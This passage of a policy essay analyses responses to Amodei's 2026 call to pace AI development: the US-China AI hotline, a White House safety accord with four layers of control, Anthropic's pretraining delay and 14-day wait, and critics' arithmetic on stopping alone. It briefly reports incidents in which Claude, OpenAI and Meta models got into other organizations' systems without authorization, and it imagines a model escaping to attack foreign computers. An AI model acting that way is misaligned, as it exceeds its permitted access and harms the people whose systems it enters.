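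Chinese commentary had also followed this pattern before the essay. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported claims by Chinese state media and commentators that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. So the chip demand probably gave Beijing a better argument for a view it already held. But most of the experts quoted in September were speaking to a state newspaper that chose whom to interview, and Chinese officials may have taken the safety argument more seriously in private. China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

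American chip controls had not stopped Beijing from discussing safety, either. In May the two governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models despite their disputes over chips, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Talks about accidents and misuse can evidently go ahead while the controls remain, but an agreement to slow down would require China to give up progress while the United States kept limiting the chips China needs to catch up.

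### A summit already on the calendar

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and again at the White House in September (CSIS, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026). Around the September visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay.

Plans for the US and China to discuss AI predated the call for pacing, which appeared twelve days before the planned meeting, so the hotline can't simply be treated as China's reply to that call. Trump had invited Xi for September 24 during a toast in Beijing in May, according to WOKV (2026). By July the press was reporting that frontier AI risks would be near the top of the agenda. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* named Bessent as leader of the American side. It also quoted the consultant Paul Triolo,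 who expected the governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The essay therefore caused neither the summit nor its discussion of AI. It might still have made a hotline more likely. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance of one without the essay and a 65 percent chance with it, and that the essay did not put anyone off the idea. Given that a hotline followed, the chance that the essay made the difference is

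(0.65 − 0.60) / 0.65 ≈ 8 percent.

If the essay had raised the chance of a hotline from 40 to 60 percent, the probability that it caused the hotline would be 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the long preparation favors the lower estimate. Neither government had to slow any research to set up a hotline, so the hotline would be weak evidence of reciprocity even if the essay had caused it.

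The hotline is still useful. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. The hotline could also help the governments negotiate soon after a frightening incident, when rivals have in the past been more willing to accept limits. Washington and Moscow set up a similar hotline after Kennedy's speech in June 1963, when they too were already planning to talk.

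### An accord without penalties

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it recommends for companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
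2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

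This was the widest response to Amodei's first step. Six companies accepted outside checks in principle, including Meta, which was not among the four that endorsed pacing on September 12. But in Mascellino's description, the auditors report to the company's own board. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, have roughly the same access as employees and can publish most of what they find. A competitor or the Chinese government would learn much less from an audit that only a board committee reads.

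The accord also leaves out the second step. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a signatory could follow all four and still race. Signatories could use the regular meetings to discuss such limits, but antitrust law would still apply to any agreement on delays.

So Trump had not changed his mind. Two weeks earlier he had declined to slow AI down, and the accord let him show concern about safety without slowing it down. Signing also required little of the companies. Even a company that meant to ignore the accord would have signed it, because refusing would have attracted attention and breaking the promise carried no legal penalty. The most it could lose was some public trust if caught.

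The essay probably had more influence on the accord than on the hotline, because it had called for outside checks seventeen days earlier. A series of accidents was another likely cause of the accord, because it gave the White House its own reason to act. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. One of OpenAI's incidents had also helped persuade Amodei to write the essay, so the essay and the accord may partly share a cause.

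### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's first measures that could delay anything came on November 30, eleven weeks after the essay. It had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Lotz reports that it would wait longer if necessary. It also adopted the 14-day waiting period.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, he writes that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest competitor and stopped all progress for six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead. But its research continues during the delay. If the delay sets Anthropic back only the two to three days that Lifland estimates, it loses about 3 percent of its lead. Amodei is counting how long the start of a training run is delayed, while Lifland is estimating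 how long the arrival of dangerous capabilities is delayed. A competitor deciding whether Anthropic has made a real sacrifice should care more about the delay to capabilities.

The delay followed Osgood's rules less closely than the evaluators did. Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun, so nobody could watch the company keep its word about when to stop. It also didn't link the delay to any particular response, so a competitor that wanted to reciprocate could not tell what would count as a match or whether one would lead Anthropic to do more.

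Outsiders have some protection against a fake delay, because the embedded evaluators can check whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also expects that an employee would expose the company if it raced ahead while claiming to pause. Another commenter doubts that Amodei would cheat now, because he would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little gain unless superintelligence were only months away. That is a good reason to believe this delay is real, but it gives little assurance about the next one, because the temptation to cheat would be greatest close to superintelligence, when restraint would matter most.

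Investors reacted differently to the September essay and the November measures. AI stocks plunged after the first calls to slow down, according to an Associated Press headline that ran alongside Castillo and Chan's report. Anthropic's own shares rose after it announced its delay, though Parekh notes that they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Even so, investors seem to have feared a general slowdown in September but seen little threat to Anthropic's profits in the November measures.

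The waiting period drew the harshest criticism. Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, and that nothing useful happens during each wait. On these generous assumptions, Anthropic's policy would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, and the longer wait would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whether or not its competitors do, and would prefer it to stop building such systems altogether.

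### Whether Anthropic should have stopped alone

Häggström supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone makes things worse if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance when a competitor does.

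That comparison leaves out the hope that others will follow. Suppose that if everyone stopped, the chance of a good outcome would be 95 percent, and let q be the chance that Anthropic's halt persuades them. Stopping is then at least as good as continuing if

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) ≥ 0.80,

so q has to be at least 57 percent. The autumn gives little reason for such confidence. Competitors praised the September essay within hours, but OpenAI's one reported training delay followed an accident of its own.

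The 20-point safety advantage that Anthropic gives itself in this argument is more doubtful than the arithmetic. OpenAI's leaders may believe that they are the careful ones and keep going for the same reason. If Anthropic were only 5 points safer than its competitors, so that AI had a 75 percent chance of going well in the competitors' hands, q would have to be only 25 percent.

A longer waiting period would be a compromise between 14 days and stopping. Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google did the same, but antitrust law makes such conditional offers risky. That risk is a reasonable argument for legislation, which would bind every American company at once. It does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, since antitrust law does not prevent a company from deciding alone to wait 30.

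Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind these measures. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy the leader's responsible practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws competitors into a race to superintelligence, and he considers its present safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that his method works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying at the front. But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about China. He supports the chip bills and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. So one can accept Amodei's argument for export controls and still think he has restrained his own company far too little.

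Lifland gives more credit to the individual measures. He supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators in every frontier company. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, although he expects many disputed decisions. He thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly as practice, because a company that has tried a short wait will know more about how to run a long one. His main complaint is that the November essay rarely mentions international coordination, which he thinks is necessary to make the risk very small.

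On the day Amodei published that essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should be able to surpass human intelligence. In Lotz's account, these proposals were for the whole industry and did not include a waiting period at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. In China, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, six weeks after the first essay. Neither company's conduct shows a slowdown in response to Anthropic, though in December it was too early to judge the response to measures only days old.

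Betz reported on December 7 that Amodei supports a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Like Churchill's naval holiday, this is a conditional offer, and it commits Anthropic to nothing unless Beijing accepts. Only the American government can offer what Beijing would most want in return, such as American restraint by law, inspections of other companies' data centers or relief from chip controls.
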